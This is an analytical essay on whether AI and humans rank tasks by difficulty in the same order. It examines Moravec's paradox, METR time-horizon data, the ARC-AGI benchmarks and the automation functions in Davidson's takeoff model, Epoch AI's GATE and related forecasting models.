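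Other measures of human difficulty predict machine difficulty less well than time does, even in programming. METR found that o1, an OpenAI model, did not do significantly worse on freelance programming jobs that paid more. This is surprising, because clients presumably pay more for jobs that take a person longer or demand more skill.

Outside software, even the time a task takes people can be a poor guide to how well models do it. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, tested 41 language models on more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work from a database of US occupations. Workers with experience of the job estimated how long each task took and judged whether a manager would accept the model's answer without changes. They judged about 60% of the answers acceptable. For tasks that took people ten times as long, the share was only 6.6 percentage points lower,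 at about 53%. If it had fallen as steeply as METR found, it would have been about 17%.

Two things may have weakened the measured relationship. The researchers used GPT-4 to choose tasks on which a language model was likely to save time, which would have removed many of the hardest ones. Workers' estimates of time are also less accurate than measured times, and errors in the estimates would make time seem less related to success. But these probably don't explain the whole difference. In about half the groups of occupations, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between human time and success.

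METR suggests that the time a task takes people predicts its difficulty for machines when a longer task has more steps that must all go right. One serious mistake can stop a program from running, so every additional step is another chance to fail, whereas a long report can still be acceptable with one mediocre paragraph. The same idea explains why the length of a video matters so little, since a question about a long video may depend on only a few moments in it. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes.

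How easily someone can check the result may matter too. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new measurements that METR published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement and are hard for people too, so these results count against the popular version of the paradox. They also suggest that a model can master long programming tasks without gaining equally good judgement.

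### Puzzles chosen because people can solve them

The ARC-AGI benchmarks were for several years the standard examples of reasoning that is easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on a competition to solve them, describes how the organisers tested the puzzles on people. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private test for ARC-AGI-1 and together solved every puzzle in it. For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the organisers kept only the puzzles that at least two people solved.

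ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. Players have to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. People can solve all the games, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, but this means only that at least one person can solve each game. The score also depends on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the records of play that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI has an interest in making the test look hard, but its estimate illustrates that games people can solve are not necessarily easy for most people.

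When the benchmark was released, all the leading AI models scored below 1%, according to ARC Prize's paper introducing it. By late July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, its successor, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter.

The harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, but discards its private reasoning after every action and drops the oldest moves as the record of the game grows. The Provider Adapter keeps the reasoning and summarises long histories. OpenAI had already shown that the same two changes raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. For Astra, the harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, well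 above its best result with the Standard harness.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports, including TNW's own, often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The comparison is misleading because the two models used different harnesses. When both used the Standard harness, Astra still scored about eight times as high as GPT-5.6 Sol.

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it treats all developers alike and because a future AGI should be able to manage with it. The harness is reasonable for comparing models with each other, but less suitable for comparing them with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Part of the models' apparent difficulty with new games came from having to play them without most of their earlier reasoning.

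The remaining difficulty, finishing the games in few actions, did not last long either. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

These benchmarks show that some tasks were easy for people and hard for AI, so the two orders of difficulty don't always agree. But they can't show how common such tasks are, because the designers deliberately looked for them and ARC Prize designs harder benchmarks as AI improves. The whole series therefore comes from one quadrant of Narayanan's plot.

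### Seeing, clicking and driving

Moravec's own examples were perception and movement. Computer vision is the best historical test, because researchers used to cite it as a typical hard problem for AI. Around 2012, computers became dramatically better at recognising objects in photographs when researchers began to train neural networks on graphics chips, and people then stopped using vision as an example of the paradox. Narayanan notes that most of the scientific ideas behind the breakthrough existed by the 1980s, before Moravec published *Mind Children*.

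Narayanan takes the breakthrough in computer vision as a warning against assuming that robotics will stay hard, and he is right that a whole class of hard tasks can become much easier within a few years. The breakthrough is weaker evidence against Moravec's own view. Moravec thought vision was hard because it needed a lot of computing power, and Narayanan agrees that the breakthrough had to wait for graphics chips.

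Vision also didn't become easy for machines all at once. In OSWorld, a test in which models operate an ordinary computer by looking at the screen, people succeeded about 73% of the time and took a median of 112 seconds, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*. The best AI systems at the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time. METR reports that the benchmark's creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. These systems could often work out what to do but couldn't reliably click in the right place, which is very close to the contrast Moravec had in mind.

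METR estimated in 2025 that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning. With a fiftyfold gap, a visual computer-use task that takes a person two minutes was about as hard for AI as a programming task that takes a person 100 minutes. The estimate is rough, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. But the gap is too large for the details of the method to account for it. Computer-use horizons were growing about as fast as software horizons, roughly two years behind.

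Models have continued to improve at computer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a success rate of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations, compared with 65.7% at about 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. These are the developer's own figures, and they are for a different version of the test from the one behind the earlier human score of 73%, so they don't show that Astra performs as well as people.

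METR found that the performance of Tesla's driver-assistance software doubled about every 20 months, while time horizons in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months. The slower progress in driving fits Moravec's paradox, but one company's system is weak evidence about movement in general.

None of this evidence covers household work such as folding clothes or loading a dishwasher. METR's comparison included no robot that handles objects, and lists RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, only as a possible future experiment. Mertens and colleagues excluded purely physical work. The two largest comparisons of human and machine difficulty therefore leave out the tasks for which Moravec's claim is most plausible, which biases them towards finding that tasks harder for humans are also harder for machines.

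Nguyen and Fithian suggest that a measure of difficulty other than human time might work better in robotics. Picking up a cup and picking up a grape each take a person about a second, so we can't learn which is harder for a robot by timing people.

### Agreement within a field, gaps between fields

Human and machine difficulty can agree within software tasks even if a model can handle much longer tasks in programming than in computer use. A model with a horizon of 100 minutes in programming and two minutes in computer use, and a slope of 0.6 in both, would succeed about 74% of the time at a 30-minute programming task and about 35% of the time at a four-minute computer-use task. The computer-use task would be much harder for the model even though it takes a person much less time. Within each field, shorter tasks would still be easier for both people and the model.

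In software, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI too, which contradicts the popular version of the paradox. In many other kinds of office work, how long a task takes people predicts AI's success weakly or not at all, and this fits the weaker version. Across fields, the evidence supports something close to Moravec's original observation, that AI can be far behind people at one kind of task and do well at another that people find harder.

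A forecaster using this would have to measure the gap for each field separately, because its size can't be inferred from human difficulty. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. The gaps can also close quickly, as they did for recognising objects and for the ARC-AGI-3 games. Even a large, stable gap wouldn't rule out a single ordering for machines, since mouse work could rank higher for machines than for people. Testing for a single ordering requires comparing AI models with each other.

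## How forecasting models turn compute into automated tasks

Forecasters who assume a single ordering still have to decide how the tasks are spaced along it. They do this with an *automation function*, a curve that gives the share of tasks AI can do at each level of effective compute. The curve doesn't identify those tasks, and none of the four models below includes a ranking of specific ones, such as bookkeeping before plumbing.

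Forecasters usually base the curve on Moravec's picture of a flooded landscape. Tom Davidson, who studied the question for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, reproduces the picture in his full *Takeoff speeds report*. He asks readers to imagine that each task covers land in proportion to the money people earned from it in 2020, so a task that brought in 1% of all pay covers 1% of the land. Workers worldwide earn roughly $50 trillion a year, so AI that can do the tasks on 20% of the land could do work worth about $10 trillion a year.

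### Davidson's gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long AI will take to get from 20% of cognitive tasks to 100%. He starts at 20% because AI might reach 5% through a few isolated successes, such as self-driving cars, and by 50% it might already have transformed the economy. He needs an estimate of the effective compute required for each of the two shares. The ratio between them is the *FLOP gap*, and the time to cross it is

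years = gap in OOMs / growth of effective compute in OOMs per year.

In the full report's example, training a weaker AI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁰ FLOP, and training one that can do everything with the same algorithms would take 10³⁶, a gap of 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs). Spending on the largest training run grows at 30% a year, the FLOP each dollar buys at 40%, and software efficiency at 40%. Effective compute is the product of the three. Davidson's growth rates are instantaneous, like continuously compounded interest, so they add up to 110% for effective compute. Over a year, it grows by a factor of e¹·¹, or about 3, which is 0.48 OOMs. Crossing 6 OOMs therefore takes about 13 years.

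Mistaking 110% for ordinary annual growth, a factor of 2.1 a year, would give an estimate of almost 19 years to close the gap. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest it recently has, closing the same gap would take six years.

Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10³² FLOP to do 20% of tasks and 10³⁶ to do all of them, a gap of 4 orders of magnitude, though he finds anything from 1 to 8 plausible. He interpolates the shares in between using what the full report calls a "pretty hacky method". In one illustration, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³¹ FLOP, 50% at 10³⁴ and 100% at 10³⁶. A straight line on a logarithmic scale would give 68% at 10³⁴, so this illustration concentrates tasks towards the high-compute end. Davidson says that small changes to the intermediate figures don't affect his results much.

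The share of automated tasks also affects how fast effective compute grows, because some of those tasks are in AI research. In a simplified version of his model, the effort going into software research is

effort = *H*¹⁻ᶠ × *A*ᶠ,

where *H* is the number of human researchers, *A* is the effective compute used to run AI researchers, and *f* is the share of research tasks AI can do. Suppose *H* grows at 25% a year and *A* at 100%. Research effort then grows at 25% when AI can do none of the tasks, at about 44% when it can do a quarter of them, and at about 81% when it can do three quarters.

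In the full model, the tasks AI can't do can limit the gains from automating the rest. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, this limit is modeled separately for goods and services, hardware research and software research. With Davidson's best guesses, crossing the 4-OOM gap takes about 12 years if AI doesn't help with research or the economy, and about 5 if it does. When he varies the assumptions over 10,000 simulations, the median falls to about 3 years, partly because many of the simulations have a smaller gap.

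A wider gap between the compute needed to automate the first 20% of tasks and the compute needed to automate all of them takes longer to cross, but it can also make full automation arrive sooner. If the requirement for all tasks stays at 10³⁶ FLOP, a wider gap means that AI can do the first 20% with less compute, so it starts to speed up research earlier.

### What Davidson has to assume

Davidson's calculation requires a threshold for every task, all on one scale. The single scale matters most when he accounts for software progress. He starts from image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score halved about every 16 months, and assumes that software for AGI improves about half as fast. One reason is that researchers get clear feedback on image recognition, which they won't have for AGI because nobody has built it yet. Another is that the areas where people measure progress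 may be improving faster than the rest.

Both reasons are sensible, but they imply that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for some tasks faster than for others. Davidson's slower rate may be a fair average for AI as a whole, but an average can't show whether two tasks will switch order in the ranking.

He relies less on nesting, the claim that a system past a higher threshold can do everything below it, because he counts a task as soon as any AI system can do it. However, he compares the thresholds with the size of the *largest single training run*. Suppose the hardest tasks required a hundred separate systems, each trained with 10³⁶ FLOP. Developers would need 10³⁸ FLOP in total, and at the growth rate in the 13-year example, they might have to wait about four more years. His dates therefore assume that one or a few very large training runs can cover many tasks.

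Davidson acknowledges that the framework is rough. It leaves out data and training environments, and it treats every algorithmic improvement as a reduction in the compute needed. He suggests that a fuller version might use a combined gap in compute and data, which developers could cross with more of either. He also says that the share of tasks AI can do is hard to measure, and warns that such measures risk being "made-up concepts derived from a growth model".

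The shorter post *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* lists features that make a task easier for AI than for people. They include similarity to what the model does in training, answers that are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes that do little harm. A task can have some of these features without the others. Writing a sonnet is close to what a language model does in training, but no program can reliably test whether the sonnet is good. A program can check a circuit design by simulating it, but there are far fewer circuit designs than poems to learn from. The automation function has to reduce all such differences to a single number for each task.

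### The curve in GATE

*GATE*, which Epoch AI published in March 2025, contains an explicit formula for the curve. Below a starting level of effective compute, the share of tasks AI can do stays constant. Above the level needed for full automation, it is 1. In between, it is

*f*(*C*) = *f*₀ + (1 − *f*₀) × (log *C* − log *S*) / (log *T* − log *S*).

The symbols mean:

- *C*: the effective compute of the largest training run, raised by a factor for extra inference compute
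- *f*(*C*): the share of labour tasks AI can do at that level
- *f*₀: the share it can do at the start
- *T*: the effective compute needed for all tasks
- Δ: the FLOP gap in OOMs
- *S*: the level at which the share starts to rise, equal to *T* / 10^Δ

The fraction on the right is the part of the gap that AI has already crossed, measured in OOMs.

Suppose AI can do a tenth of tasks at the start, full automation needs 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap is 4 OOMs. The share begins to rise at 10³² FLOP. At 10³⁴, AI has crossed two of the four OOMs, so it can do

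0.1 + 0.9 × 2/4 = 0.55,

or 55% of tasks. Every additional OOM adds 22.5 percentage points. With a gap of 8 OOMs and the same endpoint, the rise would begin at 10²⁸, and AI could already do 77.5% of tasks at 10³⁴.

Epoch AI chooses the starting share so that spending on computing as a fraction of GDP in the model matches the actual figure, rather than by counting tasks. It uses a straight line on a logarithmic scale for convenience, and says the model would work with any other curve. It also acknowledges that there is very little evidence for setting the automation function's parameters. The 55% is therefore a good illustration of how the formula works, but it isn't a measurement.

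### One number for two costs

A task's training threshold, written *f*⁻¹(*i*), is the amount of training compute at which the curve reaches the task's index *i* (its place in *GATE*'s order). In the example, the task at 0.55 has a threshold of 10³⁴ FLOP.

The same index helps determine how much it costs to *run* AI on the task. *GATE* calculates the compute needed per unit of time to match one human worker as

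*R* = max(1, *f*⁻¹(*i*) / *L*)ᵐ × 10^(γ₀ + γ₁*i*).

Here *L* is the effective compute of the largest training run, and the exponent *m* is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of inference compute that can replace one OOM of training compute. The first part is a penalty for using a model that is too small for the task, and it equals 1 when the model is large enough. The last part is the minimum compute needed to run the task. γ₀ sets this minimum for the simplest task, and the most complex task needs γ₁ OOMs more.

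Suppose γ₀ is 14, γ₁ is 2, *m* is 2, and we measure runtime compute in FLOP per second. The task at 0.55 then needs at least 10¹⁵·¹, or about 1.3 × 10¹⁵, FLOP per second. If the largest training run has reached 10³⁴ FLOP, this minimum is enough. If it has only reached 10³³ FLOP, the run is ten times too small, and the penalty of 10² means the task needs a hundred times as much runtime compute. With 10²⁰ FLOP per second available, one could run the equivalent of about 79,000 workers in the first case and about 790 in the second.

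The index thus gives tasks the same ranking by training threshold as by the minimum compute needed to perform them. For real tasks, the two rankings may differ. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that when a model has to wait a long time to learn whether it acted well, training it takes more compute but running it doesn't. Choosing which crop to plant might be such a task. A farmer finds out only after the harvest whether the choice was good, so learning could take an enormous amount of training, while each decision might take very little computation. *GATE* can't represent a task that takes a lot of compute to learn but little to perform, because a high index makes both requirements high.

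Davidson's full model also links the compute needed to run AI to the share of tasks it can do, though more loosely. He assumes that running AI takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the first 20% of tasks and 10¹⁷ for AGI, a range that spans fewer orders of magnitude than the training thresholds.

*GATE* also relies on nesting more directly than Davidson does. Epoch AI assumes that the most advanced models carry out all automated tasks, including the simple ones. It acknowledges that smaller models might sometimes do the simple tasks more cheaply, but expects this to make little difference. That is plausible for cost, but the assumption also implies that the newest model can do everything earlier AI could do.

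### What GATE leaves out

Epoch AI describes the set of tasks in *GATE* as simple and static. Tasks differ only in complexity, and new ones never appear. The model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work. Epoch AI thinks this omission is likely to be particularly important because AI has progressed more slowly in the physical world. Epoch AI left the distinction out partly because there were no good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or of how robots would turn compute into work.

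In *GATE*, incentives can change when AI automates a task but not the order in which it automates tasks. If an ageing country wanted robots to care for its elderly, it could invest more in AI and reach every threshold sooner. It could not move elderly care ahead of another task by collecting data on it or designing robots for it, although a real company would probably try to do so that way.

Epoch AI has a similar worry about algorithms. Some improvements reduce the compute needed for tasks AI can already do. Others, such as a new model architecture, might make a previously impossible task possible while saving hardly any compute on the rest. *GATE* can represent both only as an increase in effective compute. Epoch AI concludes that AI might therefore reach important thresholds earlier or later than *GATE* predicts.

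An optional part of *GATE* lets investors be unsure which automation curve is right and learn as AI progresses. This is useful for studying uncertainty about the size of the gap. But every curve they can choose from puts the tasks in one order, so the model cannot represent an investor who doubts that such an order exists.

### When there is no last task

Davidson and Epoch AI both assume that a finite amount of effective compute is enough to automate all the tasks in their models. Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* leaves this open. It uses a distribution of tasks by complexity, and much of its economic analysis depends on the shape of that distribution. In the model, machines can do the share of tasks whose complexity is below an index of technology.

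If there is a most complex task, the index eventually passes it and machines can do every task. If the distribution has an infinite tail, some tasks always remain above the index. One way to see how much this matters is to assume that the index rises in step with effective compute, and to compare the *GATE* example with a distribution in which each additional OOM automates a quarter of the remaining tasks.

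| Effective compute | *GATE* example | Infinite tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10³² FLOP | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 10³³ FLOP | 32.5% | 32.5% |
| 10³⁴ FLOP | 55.0% | 49.4% |
| 10³⁵ FLOP | 77.5% | 62.0% |
| 10³⁶ FLOP | 100.0% | 71.5% |

The two curves agree exactly over the first OOM, so a forecaster who had watched AI go from 10% of tasks to 32.5% couldn't tell which one it was following. Three OOMs later, one curve has reached full automation, while the other is still below 75% and won't reach 95% until about 10⁴² FLOP. Both curves assume a perfect single ordering of tasks, so even a forecaster who knew that such an ordering existed could be badly wrong about how long AI will take to automate them all.

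Korinek and Suh focus mainly on wages. If the tail of complex tasks is thick enough, there is always enough work for people, and wages may rise forever. If there is a most complex task and machines reach it, wages collapse. Wages can also fall earlier if machines take over tasks faster than the economy accumulates the capital that makes the remaining workers productive.

These results depend on every task having a place on a single scale of complexity. They don't depend on nesting, because the index describes technology as a whole. Korinek and Suh are more cautious than Davidson about the endpoint and work through several scenarios instead of defending one distribution. Their ordering covers only atomistic tasks, which makes it more plausible that each task has a definite complexity. But it also makes the distribution much harder to estimate, because nobody has a list of all these tasks.

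### From time horizons to coding tasks

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, released its AI Futures Model in December 2025. The part of it that deals with programming uses an automation function for coding tasks alone. It aims to find the effective compute needed for an *automated coder*, AI that can do all of them, and it gets there in several steps:

1. Start with the trend in time horizons by the date each AI model came out.
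2. Simulate AI progress as if only people did the research, to estimate how much effective compute goes with each date. This turns the trend over time into a trend over effective compute.
3. Extend the trend until the horizon is long enough for an automated coder, and read off the effective compute.
4. Draw a schedule for the share of coding tasks AI can do, with 100% at that level of compute. Choose the rest of the schedule so that it matches an estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today.
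5. Use the schedule to calculate how much coding work people and AI can do together as effective compute grows.

The fourth step infers the number of automated tasks from a speed-up. In Davidson's simplified account of automation, if AI takes over a share *x* of the tasks in a job, people can concentrate on the others, and output rises by a factor of at least 1 / (1 − *x*). If AI made programmers 1.25 times as productive, it could therefore have automated at most 20% of their tasks. The inference depends on an accurate estimate of the speed-up, and it does not show which tasks make up the 20%.

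The third step extrapolates the trend very far. The developers have used about 130 years as one value for the horizon of an automated coder. If these are working years of 2,000 hours, that is 260,000 hours, so the trend has to continue for about 14 doublings beyond METR's 16-hour limit.

The developers use time horizons only to locate the automated coder on the scale of effective compute, and they don't claim this is the only way to do it. They would have liked to check the result with other methods, such as the comparisons with biology that Davidson's work builds on. They describe the schedule of automated tasks as a standard technique in economics, but not necessarily a good one. They think a model of how programmers hand work to AI and review the results would be more accurate, but they hadn't worked one out in time for the release.

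This part of the model has an important advantage over *GATE* and Davidson's model because it needs a common scale only for coding tasks, so it doesn't require ranking writing a compiler against fixing a tap. How long a task takes humans has also predicted AI's success best in software.

The model depends on time horizons and the share of automated coding tasks rising together. Suppose a new training method made AI much better at writing long programs with precise specifications but no better at working out what a vague request means. Measured time horizons could grow quickly while programmers went on doing nearly as much of their work as before. The schedule would then overstate how many tasks had been automated.

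The developers would like to interpret effective compute in their model as a general measure of AI capability. Any improvement that makes AI more capable could then count as an increase in effective compute, so the forecast would depend less on FLOP counts. It would depend more, however, on whether a single number can describe capability at different coding tasks.

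## How far apart the thresholds are

Nobody has measured the FLOP gap between automating the first 20% of cognitive tasks and automating all of them. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* estimates it from eight kinds of indirect evidence and gives each a weight from 1 to 5.

| Evidence | What Davidson takes from it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for AGI | Limits the gap from above | 5 |
| What AI could do in 2022 | Limits where the gap can start | 3 |
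| How long a model waits for feedback in training | More than 5 OOMs | 2 |
| Differences between domains | More than 3 OOMs, best guess 5, 8 plausible | 4 |
| Differences within one domain | More than 4 OOMs, best guess 5 | 3 |
| Animal brains | Best guess 3 OOMs, 1 plausible | 2 |
| Human brains | Best guess 2 to 3 OOMs, 0.5 plausible | 3 |
| Difficulty of automating only part of a job | A smaller gap | 4 |

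Davidson's overall guess of about 4 orders of magnitude depends on how much compute AGI needs. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, the guess falls to 2 or 3, and if it needs 10³⁸ or more, it rises to 5 or 6. The blog Astral Codex Ten describes the reasoning as "a lot of hand-wavy considerations", which seems fair, and Davidson calls his conclusions very tentative.

### How wide the gap could be

When Davidson wrote, the largest training run was for PaLM, a Google language model, and took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. He puts the requirement for AGI at 10³⁶ FLOP, about 12 OOMs more. AI in 2022 was far from doing 20% of cognitive tasks, so the gap had to start well above PaLM's compute and be smaller than 12 OOMs.

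Davidson estimates how far above by extrapolating AI's economic value. He supposes that AI could already add $500 billion a year to the economy, about 1% of what the world pays for labour. AI's value had been doubling roughly every two years, while the largest training runs grew tenfold over the same period. Going from 1% to 20% takes a little over four doublings, and so a little over four OOMs of training compute, which puts the start above 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Davidson doesn't trust the market figures much, so he settles for a start above 10²⁷ and probably above 10²⁸. If AGI takes 10³⁶ FLOP, the gap could be about 8 OOMs.

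The third row concerns what forecasters call *horizon length*, the amount of data a model must process to tell whether a change to it was an improvement. This is unrelated to METR's time horizons. If the first tasks need one second of data to judge each change and the last ones need a year, the last ones take 30 million times as much training compute, or 7.5 OOMs more, for a model of the same size. Davidson expects a smaller contrast, perhaps between ten seconds and a month, which gives about 5 OOMs. He gives this difference little weight because it is debatable whether horizon length is a useful concept.

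### Language benchmarks

The row on differences between domains matters most for ranking tasks, because it compares tasks directly. Most of it comes from Lukas Finnveden, who asked in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020) how quickly OpenAI's language model GPT-3 would improve as it was made larger. OpenAI had published scores for eight models of different sizes on benchmarks in 11 categories, including translation, factual questions, reading comprehension, arithmetic and unscrambling words.

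Finnveden first put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (score − score from guessing) / (best possible score − score from guessing).

A model that gets 60% on a four-choice test where the best possible score is 95% has a normalised score of (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 0.5. He then plotted these scores against each model's error in predicting text and extended the trends with both straight lines and S-shaped curves. He converted the error into training compute using published *scaling laws*, which are formulas for how this error falls with more compute and data.

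Performance improved at surprisingly similar rates in most categories. The exceptions were arithmetic, unscrambling and ANLI, a test whose questions people wrote to fool language models. In arithmetic and unscrambling, performance didn't improve at all across the smaller models, then improved very fast across the larger ones. Tasks like these have a threshold, but no one could have located it by testing only the smaller models.

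Davidson read the distances off Finnveden's graphs. With straight lines, the first benchmark passes 90% about 4 OOMs before the last, and with S-shaped curves, about 5 OOMs before. He then made several adjustments:

1. He left out text completion, which is almost the same as what GPT-3 does in training. This reduced the distance to about 4 OOMs.
2. He allowed for better scaling laws, which reduced it to about 3.
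3. He added 2 OOMs because researchers choose benchmarks that are neither trivial nor hopeless for current models, whereas paid work varies much more.

About 3 of the final 5 OOMs therefore come from extrapolation and the other 2 from judgement. The third adjustment is surely in the right direction, but the data don't determine whether it should be 2 OOMs, 1 or 6. Both sets of curves also leave out ANLI, the benchmark on which GPT-3 did worst, so the extrapolated part is probably too small.

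### AlphaStar and GPT-1

Davidson's other cross-domain comparison is between two neural networks of about the same size. AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, has 139 million parameters, and GPT-1, an early language model, has 117 million. Training took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP for AlphaStar and 10¹⁹ for GPT-1, a difference of slightly more than 4 OOMs.

AlphaStar learned by playing against a league of other versions of itself, using *reinforcement learning*, which means trying actions and adjusting to the results. GPT-1 learned by predicting text. Davidson thinks reinforcement learning usually takes several orders of magnitude more compute for a network of a given size. If some jobs need it and others need only text prediction, he expects a gap of more than four orders of magnitude.

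This is good evidence that two ways of training can need enormously different amounts of compute, but it is much weaker evidence about the thresholds of two tasks. Comparing thresholds requires systems that reach the same standard relative to people, and AlphaStar played better than nearly all people while GPT-1 wrote far worse than a competent adult. PaLM wrote much better than GPT-1 and took about 15 times as much training compute as AlphaStar. If PaLM replaces GPT-1 in the comparison, language becomes the task that needs more compute, so the comparison doesn't show which task has the higher threshold.

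### Go players, chimpanzees and IQ

Davidson looks at how much compute it takes to cross the range of human skill within one domain. In Go, the world's best player is about 2,800 points above an intermediate amateur on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. Doubling the training compute of DeepMind's Go programs added 300 to 700 points, so crossing the range takes four to nine doublings, or 1 to 3 orders of magnitude. Starting from just below professional level instead would halve this.

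For language, he estimates that GPT-3 used about 2.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-2. He guesses that two more improvements of that size would take AI from doing 20% of language tasks to doing all of them. That makes 5 OOMs, which he lowers to 4 because of better scaling laws.

The estimates from animals depend heavily on the animal. A human brain has about three times the computing power of a chimpanzee's, and better "software" perhaps adds another factor of three. Together these make a roughly tenfold difference, which becomes 2 OOMs if training compute rises with the square of a model's size. The rat comparison gives 4 to 6 OOMs, assuming rats could do 20% of cognitive tasks if bred for it. Davidson finds the chimpanzee comparison more plausible, though studying chimpanzees is unlikely to settle the question.

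He estimates that a 10% larger human brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. A tenfold increase is about 24 steps of 10%, so it would add about 110 points, enough to go from an IQ of 45 to 155. By the same square rule, covering that range takes 2 OOMs of training compute, or 1 OOM if compute rises only in proportion to size. A narrower IQ range could take 0.5 OOMs.

In all three rows, Davidson then raises the figure because AI is much better at some tasks than others, which these comparisons leave out. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 can't do in their head. The correction is reasonable, but differences between domains already have their own row. The same consideration therefore affects four rows, which makes them agree more than independent evidence would.

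### Why an average is the wrong summary

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an unsigned review of Davidson's work, rates the problems with this evidence as severe. The reviewer argues that variation within a single domain is the wrong thing to look at, because the gap is supposed to measure the distance between the useful task that is easiest for AI and the one that is hardest. Looking only at Go can overstate the gap, because hardly anyone except the very best players earns a living from it, and the progress from beginner to expert has no economic value. It can also understate the gap by leaving out differences between domains, since AI had already passed the best humans in some domains before it started to be useful in others.

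The reviewer also objects to averaging, because the estimates from brains are lower bounds at best. They concern a general ability and don't account for how unevenly machines are suited to different tasks. If one person knows that a tower is over 10 metres tall and another knows that it is over 50, they should conclude that it is over 50 rather than average the two figures and get 30.

Davidson says he based his guess partly on a weighted average of an adjusted version of his table. The best guesses in the five rows that have numbers, counting "more than 5" as 5, have a weighted average of about 4.2 OOMs. Dropping the row on variation within a domain and treating the brain estimates as lower bounds leaves 5 OOMs or more. At the growth rate in Davidson's 13-year example, an extra OOM takes about two years to cross.

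The review's best argument for a gap much wider than 4 OOMs is that separate sources of difficulty can add up. Suppose language tasks span 4 OOMs, tasks that need reinforcement learning also span 4, and reinforcement learning itself takes 4 OOMs more compute. The hardest reinforcement-learning task would then need 8 OOMs more compute than the easiest language task. The reviewer adds that this matters only if people would pay for both tasks. The AlphaStar comparison is too weak to support the figure of 4, but the reasoning holds for any figure.

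The published *Takeoff speeds report* partly addresses these objections. It includes Moravec's flooded landscape, as the reviewer had asked. The reviewer quotes a table entry of about 4 OOMs, apparently for the GPT evidence, while the published table has a lower bound of 3, a best guess of 5 and a plausible value of 8. Davidson also concedes that the comparisons within a domain and between brains underestimate the gap, but he keeps them all in the table and still gives variation within a domain a weight of 3.

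The reviewer thinks that if Davidson's kind of model is right, the gap is probably wider than Davidson thinks. The reviewer doesn't conclude that progress will be slow, because a new training method or way of prompting might make the calculation irrelevant within a few years.

### Distances that change with the algorithm

Davidson measures the gap with the algorithms of 2020, and this choice affects the distance itself. The reviewer compares two kinds of neural network, the older LSTM and the transformer, which is behind today's language models. In the measurements the review cites, the transformer's error falls faster as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute *C*, an LSTM needs

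*C*(LSTM) / *C*₀ = (*C* / *C*₀)¹·¹⁸,

where *C*₀, about 3.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, is the point at which the two do equally well. If a task's threshold depends only on this error, two tasks that are 4 OOMs apart for transformers are 4 × 1.18, or about 4.7, OOMs apart for LSTMs. The order of the tasks stays the same, but the distance between them doesn't.

Something similar happened in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla project showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. Finnveden's *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022) explains that this brought high benchmark scores closer, because the same compute now produced a better model, but pushed brain-sized models further away, because each parameter needed more data. Finnveden calculated that the median estimate based on brain size rose by about 2.5 OOMs. A forecaster who placed the first tasks by benchmarks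 and the last task by brain size would have seen the gap widen by at least that much, although no task had become harder.

### The estimates in 2026

AI may only now be reaching the range where Davidson thought the gap could start. Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every 9 to 16 months, the range *GATE* cites, then five years of better algorithms reduce it by a factor of about 13 to 100. Matching Grok 4 with 2020 algorithms would therefore take between 7 × 10²⁷ and 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. This is close to Davidson's minimum for the start of the gap, but 3 to 4 OOMs below his best guess of 10³².

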